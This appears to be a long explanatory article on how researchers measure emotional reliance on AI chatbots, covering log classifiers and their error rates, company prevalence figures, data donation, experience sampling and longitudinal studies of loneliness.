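The model first answers the five broad questions. It then checks a narrow label only if it answered yes to at least one of the broad questions that label belongs to. Otherwise, the program records a no for that label. This saves a lot of computing because most ChatGPT conversations contain little emotion.

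But the second stage can't recover anything the first stage missed. If the broad questions caught 85% of conversations in which people sought support, and the narrow question caught 90% of those, the two stages together would find about 77%. The first stage would miss Daniel's question about the soup stains on his mother's cardigan.

In the second stage, the model receives a marked message with the earlier ones for context, and outputs yes, no or unsure. It is instructed to disregard fiction that the user wants help writing. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples, and they present the results as descriptive statistics about users' habits, not as accurate classifications of single conversations. They analysed only English conversations.

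The wording of a label matters as much in log analysis as it does in a questionnaire. Distress when the chatbot is unavailable is the only narrow label directly about losing access, but its definition also covers frustration with a chatbot that is "otherwise failing to serve the user's purpose". A user who swears at the chatbot for ruining a glossary may therefore be counted as dependent.

### Why long conversations trigger more labels

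In the trial, Phang and colleagues applied the narrow labels message by message, and a single positive message was enough to label the whole conversation. Suppose the model wrongly flags one unemotional message in 100, and its errors are independent. The chance that a conversation of n unemotional messages gets the label anyway is

1 − 0.99^n

If each message has an independent 1% chance of being flagged as emotional, the chance that a conversation contains at least one flagged message is 5% for five messages, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they can look more emotional than other people even if they aren't.

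To correct for this, the team devised an adjusted score. If a conversation has N messages, of which the model flagged m, the score is the chance that a random draw of K messages would include at least one of the flagged ones:

score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With K = 10, one flagged message in 100 gives a score of 0.10, while 20 flagged messages give 0.90. When the team recalculated the trial results this way, heavier users still triggered the labels more often, though the heaviest users' scores fell relative to the rest. The paper's main results use the unadjusted method.

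The adjustment can't distinguish a false alarm from a single sincere remark. Someone who writes 99 messages about a tax return and one about having nobody else to talk to will also score 0.10.

For ChatGPT users outside the trial, the model classified each conversation as a whole, so errors did not accumulate message by message. A long conversation still contains more material that could cause an error.

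### Six thousand heavy voice users

Phang and colleagues used the classifiers to study heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which holds spoken conversations in real time. Each day they identified the 1,000 users who had sent the most voice messages, and they followed everyone who had ever made the list. These users triggered every label more often than a random sample of voice users did, and some labels more than twice as often.

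The researchers then looked at heavy users individually, keeping only the roughly 6,000 whose conversations were more than 80% in English. For most labels, most of these users triggered the label rarely, for example in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a small number did so in more than half of their conversations.

The team selected some of the heaviest users of the ChatGPT feature they expected to be most emotionally engaging, yet signs of emotion were rare for most of these users. This is good evidence against treating hours of use as a measure of emotional reliance.

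The top tenth comes from an already extreme group, so this result can't show how many ordinary users resemble it. The team also sorted users separately for each label, so the people who most often sought support may not be the ones whose chatbot most often used pet names.

The study also tracked changes over about three months. Among users with at least 14 days of activity, the share of conversations with a given label mostly stayed level or fell, though it rose for a small minority. The falls may partly reflect the selection of people after heavy use. Someone selected because they talked to ChatGPT all day during a divorce is likely to have calmer weeks afterwards, whatever the chatbot does. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may have biased their results.

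### Detecting overreliance in companion chats

Logs from companion apps are also hard to interpret because many users role-play. A user who writes "I can't live without you" may mean it or may be writing as a character.

Nguyen and colleagues read 155 donated Replika and Character.AI transcripts and removed 41 that consisted only of role-played stories before marking overreliance in the rest. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used donated chats from the same two apps and removed very short chats and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity, which cut 553 transcripts to 145. The filter removed 80% of the Character.AI transcripts but only 18% of the Replika ones, so any combined figure for the two apps would depend heavily on it. Such filters could also discard some real reliance, since a lonely person might talk to the same fictional innkeeper every night for comfort.

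Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models could find their 14 behaviours automatically. They ran openly available models on their own machines so that no private chats went to an outside company. They gave the model each message along with up to five turns before it and five after. At least one version of the detector met the team's standard for 12 of the behaviours.

The two failures were claims of not needing to talk to other people, which occurred five times in the data, and compulsive return to the chatbot, which occurred once. Compulsive return is the closest of the 14 to dependence, and human annotators agreed on it least. They had little evidence to judge it by, since only 63 participants had usable timestamps and half of those histories covered about two and a half hours or less. A habit of returning against one's own wishes would take days or weeks to appear.

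The detectors' scores also come from a test with an artificial mix of messages. To compare rare behaviours with common ones, the team used one real example of a behaviour for every four messages without it. In the full data, only about 1.4% of users' messages sought comfort from the AI. The best detector for this behaviour scored 0.78 on a measure that combines the share of real cases it found with the share of its flags that were correct. If both shares were 78%, it wrongly flagged about 5% of the messages without the behaviour. With the same error rates, only about 17% of its flags would be correct in the full data. The true figure would probably be higher, because half of the test messages without the behaviour were deliberately difficult. Nguyen and colleagues warn against applying the test results to the full data.

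### From flagged conversations to a number of users

Once conversations are labelled, the analyst must decide how many labelled conversations make someone a reliant user. If one is enough, errors accumulate again. When the classifier wrongly labels one ordinary conversation in 100, a person with 50 of them has a 39% chance of being wrongly counted as reliant. Requiring three labelled conversations reduces that chance to 1.4%, but it also excludes Daniel from any weekly count, because he has only two conversations a week.

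Measuring reliance by the share of conversations that are emotional gives a different result from counting them. If Daniel uses his chatbot only after visits, all of his conversations are emotional and he scores 100%. A woman who has 300 conversations a month, 30 of them about her loneliness, scores 10%, though a rule based on the number of emotional conversations would rank her well above him. Neither rule is wrong in general, so a study should report results under several rules.

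Emotional reliance is rare enough that even an accurate classifier can flag mostly users who aren't reliant, and no choice of threshold can remove this problem. Suppose 200 of a service's 100,000 users (0.2%) rely on it emotionally. A classifier that flags 90% of those users (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the rest (its specificity) would flag 180 users who are reliant and 998 who aren't. Only about 15% of the flagged users would be reliant.

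| | Rely on it | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 998 | 1,178 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,802 | 98,822 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,178 flagged users, about 15%, are true cases. A company that published the flagged share as its estimate would report 1.2%, six times the real figure. If it messaged every flagged user about their emotional dependence on the product, it would be mistaken about five out of six of them.

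If the error rates are known, the total can be corrected:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here the correction gives (1.178% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.2%, which is the true rate. But it needs an extremely accurate false-positive rate. If the classifier actually flagged 1.2% of unaffected users and the analyst assumed 1%, the corrected estimate would be 0.42%, about double the true rate. If it flagged 0.8%, the estimate would fall below zero. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.2 percentage points would mean checking about 10,000 unaffected users by a reliable independent method. The correction also can't show which flagged users are the true cases.

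### What the companies have published

OpenAI's large 2025 study looked at what people use ChatGPT for in general. According to Karnam and colleagues, it found that most interactions were practical guidance, information seeking or writing. These categories are too coarse for studying reliance. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) point out in *How People Use ChatGPT* that "practical guidance" does not separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice. The category could presumably also include a request for help getting through the first Christmas after a death.

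OpenAI measured something closer to emotional reliance in October 2025, when it estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, so that share would be around a million people a week. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports the company's caution that the sensitive conversations it analyzed are rare and difficult to detect and measure.

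If 0.15% is simply the share of users whom OpenAI's system flagged, then at most 0.15% of users were flagged wrongly. But the figure doesn't show how many attached users the system missed.

In a 2025 study, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, counted conversations instead of users. It defined affective conversations as personal exchanges with an emotional or psychological motive, including interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and sexual or romantic role-play. The main sample contained 4,459,238 conversations from free and Pro accounts, according to the study's appendix. ForkLog reports that 2.9% were affective, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

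Many of the conversations in the 2.9% involved no reliance, because the figure includes people who asked once how to apologise to a colleague. Giving each conversation a single label can also hide a change partway through. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) quotes Anthropic's observation that long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turn into companionship, though the user had not come for that.

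A later Anthropic analysis found that about 6% of one million conversations sought personal advice, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent*. That category included personal finance (11%) and questions about whether to take a job or move to a new city, so the figure doesn't mean that emotional use had doubled. Relationships made up 12% of the category, or about 0.7% of all the conversations.

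| Analysis | What it counted | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Signs of heightened emotional attachment | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Affective conversations | Conversations | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Companionship and role-play | Conversations | Under 0.5% |
| Anthropic, later analysis | Requests for personal advice | Conversations | About 6% |

None of these figures measures emotional reliance as a share of people.

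Donated records can make emotional use look much more common than company figures do. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied OpenAI's categories to 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The share of conversations in which people were expressing themselves, rather than asking for information or delegating a task, grew over three years from a few per cent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. Self-expression is a broader category than seeking comfort, and these donors are not typical of their countries, but a fifth is still probably more than a reader would expect from the company figures alone.

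### Who gets to see the records

A company can analyse every account it has. Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than three million conversations, with no human reading any of them, and kept only the labels. This protects privacy, but it also means nobody could check whether a surprising result arose because the classifier had mislabelled a joke.

Outsiders also have to trust the company's choice of what to count. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, an independent check on company reports. Its leaders, Shayne Longpre, formerly of the MIT Media Lab, and Anka Reuel of Stanford, found with colleagues in 2026 that company filtering removes many sensitive conversations.

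Anthropic's Economic Index starts from about a million Claude conversations and keeps only those about work, the company told Axios for *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). That filter suits a study of jobs, but the remaining data can't show how often people confide in Claude.

Even a partial filter can distort the share of conversations that are emotional. Suppose 5% of conversations are emotional, and a filter for sensitive material removes 60% of those but only 20% of the others. Emotional conversations then make up about 2.6% of what remains, roughly half the true figure.

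The Observatory's own data seldom include enough conversations from one person to show whether that person turns to a chatbot regularly. The project pooled 24,521 conversations with 52 models from about 5,000 users who had consented to earlier studies. That average of about five conversations per person is enough to show what people talk about.

In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic also had Claude read a sample of conversations and answer fixed questions written by outside researchers. The partners included a laboratory at the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that three groups took part and received only aggregate findings. The groups could ask about reliance in their own terms, but Anthropic supplied both the conversations and the model that read them.

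Data donation gives researchers the messages themselves. People in Europe can demand their records under a privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and pass them on. Karnam and colleagues paid people $5 for their ChatGPT conversations. Most of the messages were written before the request, so the donors had not been writing them for an audience, though they could have deleted the worst ones before donating the rest.

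The people who donate are not typical users. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which suits a study of change over time but rules out estimating prevalence. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited from a website for paid online tasks, and two thirds of their donors were men. The donors in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) came through a commercial data provider that paid them. People who tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else may not want to sell those conversations for $5, so the samples may underrepresent them.

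Instead of money, *AI-Wrapped* (2026) offers donors a playful summary of their own habits, including worrying and healthy patterns, in the style of music services' yearly round-ups. Curiosity may attract people who would not take part for a small payment. The site analyses only the user's messages, so it can miss their meaning. For example, it would not show that "Yes, please" was a reply to a chatbot's offer to keep the user company until they fell asleep.

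Researchers can also ask volunteers to install software that records their browsing, as McKinley and colleagues did for AI sites. These records can show someone moving from ChatGPT to Replika, which neither company could see from its own logs.

| Route | Coverage | Privacy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company analysis | All users of one service | No outsider sees messages; users rarely know about the study | Low, since the company chooses the sample, labels and results to publish |
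| Data donation | Full histories of a few hundred or thousand volunteers, usually from one service | Users consent, but researchers hold very intimate material | High |
| Browser tracking | Several services, but not phone apps | Researchers may see all browsing, though not necessarily messages | High |

### Why a log does not reveal a preference

Logs from one service are a poor guide to someone's overall use of AI. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella stress that their study covers ChatGPT and leaves out people who use AI through Gemini or an assistant inside WhatsApp. A user who disappears from one company's logs may have recovered from a difficult period or switched to a competitor, and those logs can't show which.

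Signs of trouble may also be too scattered to notice. OpenAI describes warning signs of self-harm and violence as subtle and sometimes buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. Reliance is probably even harder to find, because many of the conversations involved are ordinary.

The product also influences how people use it. In the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of the chatbot's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, with a marked increase after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model. People may have become more willing to follow suggestions, but a chatbot that ends more of its replies by suggesting a next step also gives them more suggestions to follow, which makes conversations longer.

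Phang and colleagues found a similar problem with voice. In an early sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most labels appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. But in the trial, where the researchers decided who got voice and who got text, they found no clear evidence that talking aloud makes people more emotional. The difference in the early sample probably arose because people who want an emotional conversation choose voice for it.

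The trial also compared two voice personalities. The chatbot sent more emotional messages with the more engaging personality than with the neutral one, but users did not consistently send more. A classifier that counts pet names or expressions of affection from the chatbot may therefore be measuring the personality its designers chose rather than the user's reliance.

For an economist, a choice reveals a preference only relative to the alternatives and what each would have required. A usage log records only the option someone took. Marta may send two hundred messages a day because a client insists on the tool. Daniel's message at 17:40 doesn't show whether he had tried his sister first and got no answer, or whether he would have stopped after two minutes if the chatbot's last reply hadn't ended with a question.

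## Asking people repeatedly as they use AI

Researchers can use experience sampling to ask people how they feel around the time they use a chatbot, usually by sending short questions to their phones. A usage log can show that someone opened a chatbot at 17:40, but not how they felt just before or whether they felt any better ten minutes later. A questionnaire a month later would rely on their memory of that afternoon.

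### When to ask, and what

Researchers can send these prompts at random times, at fixed times or when someone uses the AI. *Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness* used random times. For a week, a phone app prompted people eight times a day between 8 am and 10 pm, once at a random moment in each 105-minute block. In one question, they rated how lonely they had felt during the last hour on a scale from 0 to 100.

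Random prompts also arrive when people aren't using the chatbot, so they give a fair picture of how lonely someone usually is. But they often miss short, occasional sessions. On this schedule, a prompt would arrive during one of Daniel's two ten-minute sessions in fewer than one week in five. Asking about the last hour would cover about half of his sessions, but his answers would rely a little on memory.

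Prompts at fixed times are less burdensome because people know when to expect them. They suit questions about the whole day, such as whether the person talked to anyone. But a prompt at nine every evening would always reach Daniel hours after his visits to his mother, and might never come when he feels worst.

Prompts triggered by AI use collect answers during sessions. For *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a role-play chatbot modelled on Character.AI and had 102 people who already used such apps talk to it daily for a week. The program prompted them to rate their mood with an emoji when they first logged in each day, after five minutes of conversation and after five more. Like a usage log, this method misses the times when someone felt just as low but did something else, such as going for a walk. A study of reliance therefore also needs some prompts at random times.

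Before a session, the most useful questions are how the person feels, why they are opening the chatbot, and whether they tried to reach anyone else. When asked why, Marta would mostly answer that she had a glossary to finish. After the session, researchers can ask how the person feels now and whether they stayed longer than they meant to. To detect dependence, researchers also have to ask whether the person had been trying not to open the chatbot.

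The number of prompts people will tolerate is hard to predict because it depends on how long each one takes, how much it pays and what else the study demands. Even an undemanding schedule can produce too little data. In *Feasibility of Using a Wearable Device to Identify Loneliness Among Older Adults*, participants wore a device that detected speech and recorded how lonely they had felt in each six-hour stretch of the day for two weeks. The researchers got too few matching records to run their planned analysis.

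Few researchers have used experience sampling with chatbot users. Deng and colleagues come closest. To study how trust develops, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected diary entries and chat transcripts from 24 people who often used AI for emotional support. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires that people answered daily, weekly or every few months.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

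With repeated answers, researchers can examine separately whether people who use chatbots more are lonelier than people who use them less, and whether a given person is more or less lonely than usual after using one. A single survey mixes these two questions together. The questions can have opposite answers, as they do for these three invented people, who each answered ten random prompts.

| | Prompts that followed chatbot use | Average loneliness after use | Average loneliness at other times | Overall average |
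|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 2 of 10 | 12 | 22 | 20 |
| Tom | 5 of 10 | 36 | 46 | 41 |
| Ruth | 8 of 10 | 60 | 70 | 62 |

Ruth uses the chatbot most and is the loneliest, while Ines uses it least and is the least lonely. Yet all three people are 10 points less lonely after using it than at other times. A researcher who pooled all 30 answers would find an average loneliness of 45.6 after use and 36.4 at other times, and might conclude that the chatbot makes people lonelier. The average after use is higher only because more than half of those answers are Ruth's.

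A multilevel model keeps the two comparisons apart. For person j at prompt i,

loneliness_ij = a + B × ū_j + W × (u_ij − ū_j) + p_j + e_ij

Here u_ij is 1 if the person has just used the chatbot and 0 if not, and ū_j is the share of that person's prompts that followed use. B measures the difference between people, and W measures the gap between a person's loneliness just after use and at other times. The term p_j allows a person to be generally lonelier than their use would predict, and e_ij covers everything else that varies from moment to moment.

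The values a = 6, B = 70 and W = −10 fit the invented data exactly. For Tom after a session, they give 6 + 70 × 0.5 − 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 36. B = 70 means that a person is, on average, 7 points lonelier than someone whose share of prompts following use is ten percentage points lower.

Real differences between people don't always have this sign. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't. Among the users, those who scored higher for emotional dependence were lonelier. The researchers surveyed everyone once, so neither result shows how anyone changed over time.

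W also may not measure the chatbot's effect. Suppose someone's loneliness is usually 40, but they open the chatbot only when it reaches 80, and the conversation brings it down to 70. W would be +30, even though every session helped. Asking before and after each session would reveal the drop, but people who start at their loneliest will often feel better half an hour later whatever they do. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers need to compare them with people in a similar state who did something else.

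### From minutes to a week

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, made that comparison by randomly assigning people to different activities for 15 minutes. Participants rated their loneliness before and after. They also predicted how the activity would leave them feeling, on a scale from 0 (definitely less lonely) to 100 (definitely more lonely), and afterwards rated how they felt on the same scale.

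| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Predicted feeling | Actual feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 43.6 | 34.5 |
| Chatbot that they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 37.7 | 25.6 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 36.3 | 32.9 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 45.1 | 36.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | 61.2 | 63.7 |

Loneliness fell by about seven points after a conversation with either a chatbot or another person, and rose among people who sat alone with their thoughts. The groups were small, partly because the team excluded the half of its 601 recruits who failed a check on the instructions, but the results held when the team included them.

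People also felt better after talking to the chatbot than they had predicted. If this is common, people who have never confided in a chatbot will undervalue it when they put a price on it in a survey. But people's predictions for YouTube were too low by nearly as much, so the error may have little to do with AI.

De Freitas and colleagues then had people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes every day for a week. Among the 314 who finished, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. Another 246 people, who only imagined the week, predicted a drop of 4.4 points instead of the actual 5.9. This gap is statistically significant if every daily rating counts as a separate observation, but ratings from the same person are not independent. In a multilevel model, which accounts for this, the gap could easily have been chance (p = 0.17). So the evidence that people underestimate the relief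 is weaker over a week than in a single session, and the error looks modest.

The relief also showed little sign of lasting until the next day. A comparison group of 362 people answered the loneliness questions daily without talking to a chatbot. The paper gives their averages for the second, third and fifth days as 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1, close to the chatbot users' average *before* a session. The abstract of a later version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes the benefit as "momentary reductions in loneliness", which fits the data better than the title does.

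In another of the team's experiments, a caring chatbot companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, while a businesslike assistant built on the same language model lowered it by 2.1. Most of the difference seemed to come from whether people felt heard.

In the study by Deng and colleagues, mood also tended to rise during sessions, but there was no comparison group, so the study can't show that the chatbot was responsible. Among the 12 participants whose main problem was social anxiety, average daily mood fell between the first day and the sixth. The team tested several stretches of the week in four groups, so this result may be due to chance, but it illustrates how someone's mood could rise during each session and still fall over the week.

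### Over several weeks

The University of British Columbia experiment that Antipov described tested whether short-term relief accumulates. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, text a chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal, every day for two weeks. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that negative mood eased straight after texting in both texting groups. But after two weeks, only the students who had texted each other were less lonely than at the start. Those who had texted Sam were as lonely as those who had kept the journal.

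According to Petrova, Sam's messages contained more empathy than the students' did, but the students offered Sam much less empathy than they offered each other. Perhaps people need to give support as well as receive it. Fellow students can also meet in person, and a third of the people in the student group exchanged contact details at the end.

The comparison somewhat favours the students, who had briefly met in person before they began texting. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also notes that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Most participants weren't very lonely at the start, so there was little loneliness to reduce. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), an earlier thesis on the same experiment, concludes only that the chatbot's benefits were smaller.

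Older people may respond differently. Fortune (2026) mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot. The programme reported a decline in loneliness, but the decline alone doesn't show that the chatbot caused it.

Attachment to an AI can grow within a few weeks. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks in summer 2024. The researchers asked 89 of them to spend at least ten minutes a day discussing personal matters with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi, and the other 60 to use AI as usual. In weekly surveys, the first group's attachment to the AI rose by about 33 percentage points.

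This is a large increase, but the participants did not choose how to use the AI. One suggested activity was to try to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with it, so some people may have reported attachment because they thought they were supposed to develop it. The participants also rated the one product assigned to them, while the comparison group rated AI in general. And someone can grow fond of a chatbot without relying on it, as Marta has.

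Another experiment suggests that regular conversation does not quickly create dependence. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes*, people's sense of depending on AI averaged 2.66 after a period of friendly chats and 2.61 after a period of journaling, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* describes a trial in which people either talked to Replika or played word games for three weeks. The researchers predicted that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the games. Four weeks after the trial ended, they checked how much people still used whichever they had been given, which tests for a habit through behavior rather than feelings of dependence.

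### Over a year

Researchers track slower changes with a panel, in which the same people answer a survey every few months. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that between 26% and 30% of the 2,149 participants said they used chatbots socially in any given survey. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

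Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. Those who increased their use then tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. When Folk and Dunn replaced their single question about isolation with a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling less connected.

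In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests this is because the broader measure reflects a fairly stable view of oneself, which a chatbot is unlikely to change in a few months. That is plausible, but a result that depends on the choice of measure may also be a fluke. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse.

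Even if someone starts using a chatbot before they feel isolated, the chatbot may not be the cause. A slowly failing marriage could lead someone to start confiding in a chatbot in March and to feel isolated in July, even if the chatbot had no effect. Folk and Dunn accounted for breakups, relocations and other major events, but a marriage can deteriorate for years before any such event occurs.

Panel studies, like experience sampling, need to separate lasting differences between people from changes within them, which can be difficult with only a few surveys. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* had three rounds of answers and tried a model designed to separate the two, but the calculation never reached a stable solution. The paper instead used a simpler model, which can mistake a lasting difference between two students for a change in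 one of them.

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Chatbot use at the first survey did not directly predict well-being at the second. But heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those using chatbots heavily at the second survey had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Feeling low may lead people to see their friends less and use chatbots more.

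Of the 439 people, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, but those who had used them mainly for companionship were no more likely to continue than others. If seeking company from a chatbot usually led to reliance, companionship users would probably have been more likely to continue.

### How relief could lead to reliance

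A chatbot could make someone feel better every time they use it and still leave them worse off after a year. Suppose a conversation each evening lowers a woman's loneliness by 10 points for an hour, which she used to spend on the phone with friends. As those friendships fade, her usual loneliness rises by half a point a week. The relief averages about 0.6 points over a 16-hour day, so the rise outweighs it in the second week. After six months she is 13 points lonelier than when she began, but a researcher who asked her before and after a conversation would still record a 10-point drop.

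Whether this happens depends on what the chatbot replaces. If the woman used to spend the hour watching television, she may lose nothing. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but are a poor substitute for a meal.

The relief itself may be one way reliance develops. People tend to repeat whatever ends an unpleasant feeling, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. If the chatbot reliably makes bad evenings bearable, a person may turn to it sooner and try other remedies less often. The chatbot also becomes harder to replace when the person has fewer friends left to call.

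Researchers could use experience sampling to test this step by step. They could check whether people return sooner after sessions that gave them more relief than usual, and whether they contact friends less on later bad days. To distinguish reliance from dependence, researchers would also have to check whether people return on days when they had said they didn't want to. None of the chatbot studies has tested this whole sequence.

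The evidence suggests that measuring relief alone is not enough to identify reliance. Sam eased students' negative moods, yet Petrova reports that very few of them kept talking to it once the experiment ended. *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* (Wang, 2026) compared a chatbot that taught people ways to manage their emotions with one that mainly reassured them. Both gave the 380 participants about the same immediate relief, but those who had learned techniques felt more able to manage their emotions themselves. Two people could therefore report the same relief, though one might need the chatbot less the next time.

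### Missed prompts and changed behaviour

People who are very upset are unlikely to stop and rate their loneliness from 0 to 100, so their recorded average can be too low. Suppose a man's loneliness is 80 at the one prompt in five when he is upset and 30 at the rest, so his true average is 40. If he answers only 40% of the prompts when he is upset but 90% of the others, his recorded average is 35. He has answered 80% of the prompts overall, which looks respectable, but upset moments make up only 10% of his answers instead of 20%.

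The moments a survey misses may be the ones when a person turns to the chatbot. In Data & Society's *All the Lonely People*, one participant links their growing use of ChatGPT to spending a lot of time alone. If some of that time is late at night, a survey schedule that stops at 10 pm would miss those conversations. Researchers could ask about those hours the next morning. They could also use a log to check whether people skip more prompts around the times they use the chatbot. If they do, that would at least show that the missing answers are not random.

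Prompts triggered by use can hide missing answers in another way. The 2,142 mood ratings that Deng and colleagues collected are exactly three a day for seven days from each of 102 people. The record may be this complete because it covers only people who finished everything, or because the prompts appeared only when people used the chatbot. Either way, the record leaves out anyone who felt too bad to log in.

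Answering questions can also change how people feel. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness fell by about 1.4 points a day, or about 8.5 points over the week, in the group that only answered questions. The weekly fall was larger than the average drop after a chatbot session. The team suggests that people may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring. People may also have rated their loneliness higher on the first day because the questions were new. Without a comparison group, researchers could easily have attributed this fall to the chatbot.

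Asking about loneliness just before a conversation might also prompt people to talk about it, or to notice an improvement they would otherwise have ignored. De Freitas and colleagues checked for this by asking 713 people only afterwards. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among those who talked to the companion and 36.9 among those who used a chatbot limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion, so the earlier questions had not created the effect. Nobody has run a similar check on questions about reliance, although people who are asked five times a day whether they meant to open the app may well start to open it less.

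People also get tired of taking part. In the week-long experiment, 14% of those who only answered questions dropped out, compared with 23% of those who also had to talk to the chatbot. The first group's daily task took 1.4 minutes and the second's took 19.8. Chandra and colleagues lost a quarter of their participants in five weeks, and fewer than half of Folk and Dunn's participants completed all four surveys. If people who dislike the chatbot leave first, the remaining users will seem to grow fonder of it. Others stay but stop thinking about the questions, and give the same rating every time to dismiss the prompt as fast as possible.

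Asking people soon after they use AI reduces errors of memory, but it doesn't make them more honest or give them more insight into why they opened the app. A participant who has just spent 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot can guess what the researcher hopes to hear, and someone ashamed of needing the chatbot can hide that as easily when answering on a phone as when filling out a questionnaire.

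## Comparing answers and logs from the same people

Researchers can check what people say about their chatbot against what they typed into it, but few studies have had both survey answers and logs from the same people. OpenAI can link survey answers to accounts, but researchers outside the companies have to persuade people to answer questions and then hand over their conversations, which most people decline to do.

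### A survey inside ChatGPT

In mid-November 2024, Phang and colleagues showed ChatGPT users a pop-up survey with 11 multiple-choice questions. They received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from heavy users of voice mode and 2,333 from a random sample of voice users. The pop-up appeared only on the website, so it missed people who used ChatGPT only on their phones, where the new voice mode first became available.

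The team matched the survey answers of about 400 people, apparently all heavy users, to the labels its classifiers had given their conversations. People who agreed with "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" triggered the broad emotional labels more often than people who disagreed. More of their conversations also contained affection, requests for support, or remarks that treated the chatbot as human.

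The answers and labels would not have lined up like this if people had clicked through the survey at random or the classifiers had produced only noise. But the paper compares group averages, which don't show how often one person's answer and log disagree. Few users called ChatGPT a friend, so they must have been a small part of the 400. The survey and the labels also overlap, since someone who tells ChatGPT that it is their best friend will probably say the same in a survey. Both measure attachment more than reliance, so they could easily miss someone like Daniel.

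Survey answers and logs matched less closely on how heavy users differ from other people. In the survey, heavy users were only slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend or to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, but in the logs they triggered some labels more than twice as often. Part of this gap may come from comparing average answers with label frequencies. Survey answers were scored from −2 to 2, so if 5% of a group moved from "disagree" to "strongly agree", the group's average would rise by only 0.15, whereas a label's frequency would double if it went from 2% of conversations to 4%.

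### Time and dependence over 28 days

The trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab used a questionnaire to measure dependence and a log to measure time spent on ChatGPT. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, gave them ChatGPT accounts, and asked them to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. Participants received $100 for completing the study, and 981 (39%) did.

Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to almost 28. Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with it reported more emotional dependence at the end of the study (β = 0.10, p < 0.0001), after controlling for their earlier scores, age, gender and version of the task. Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total time and found clear increases in dependence only in the highest tenths.

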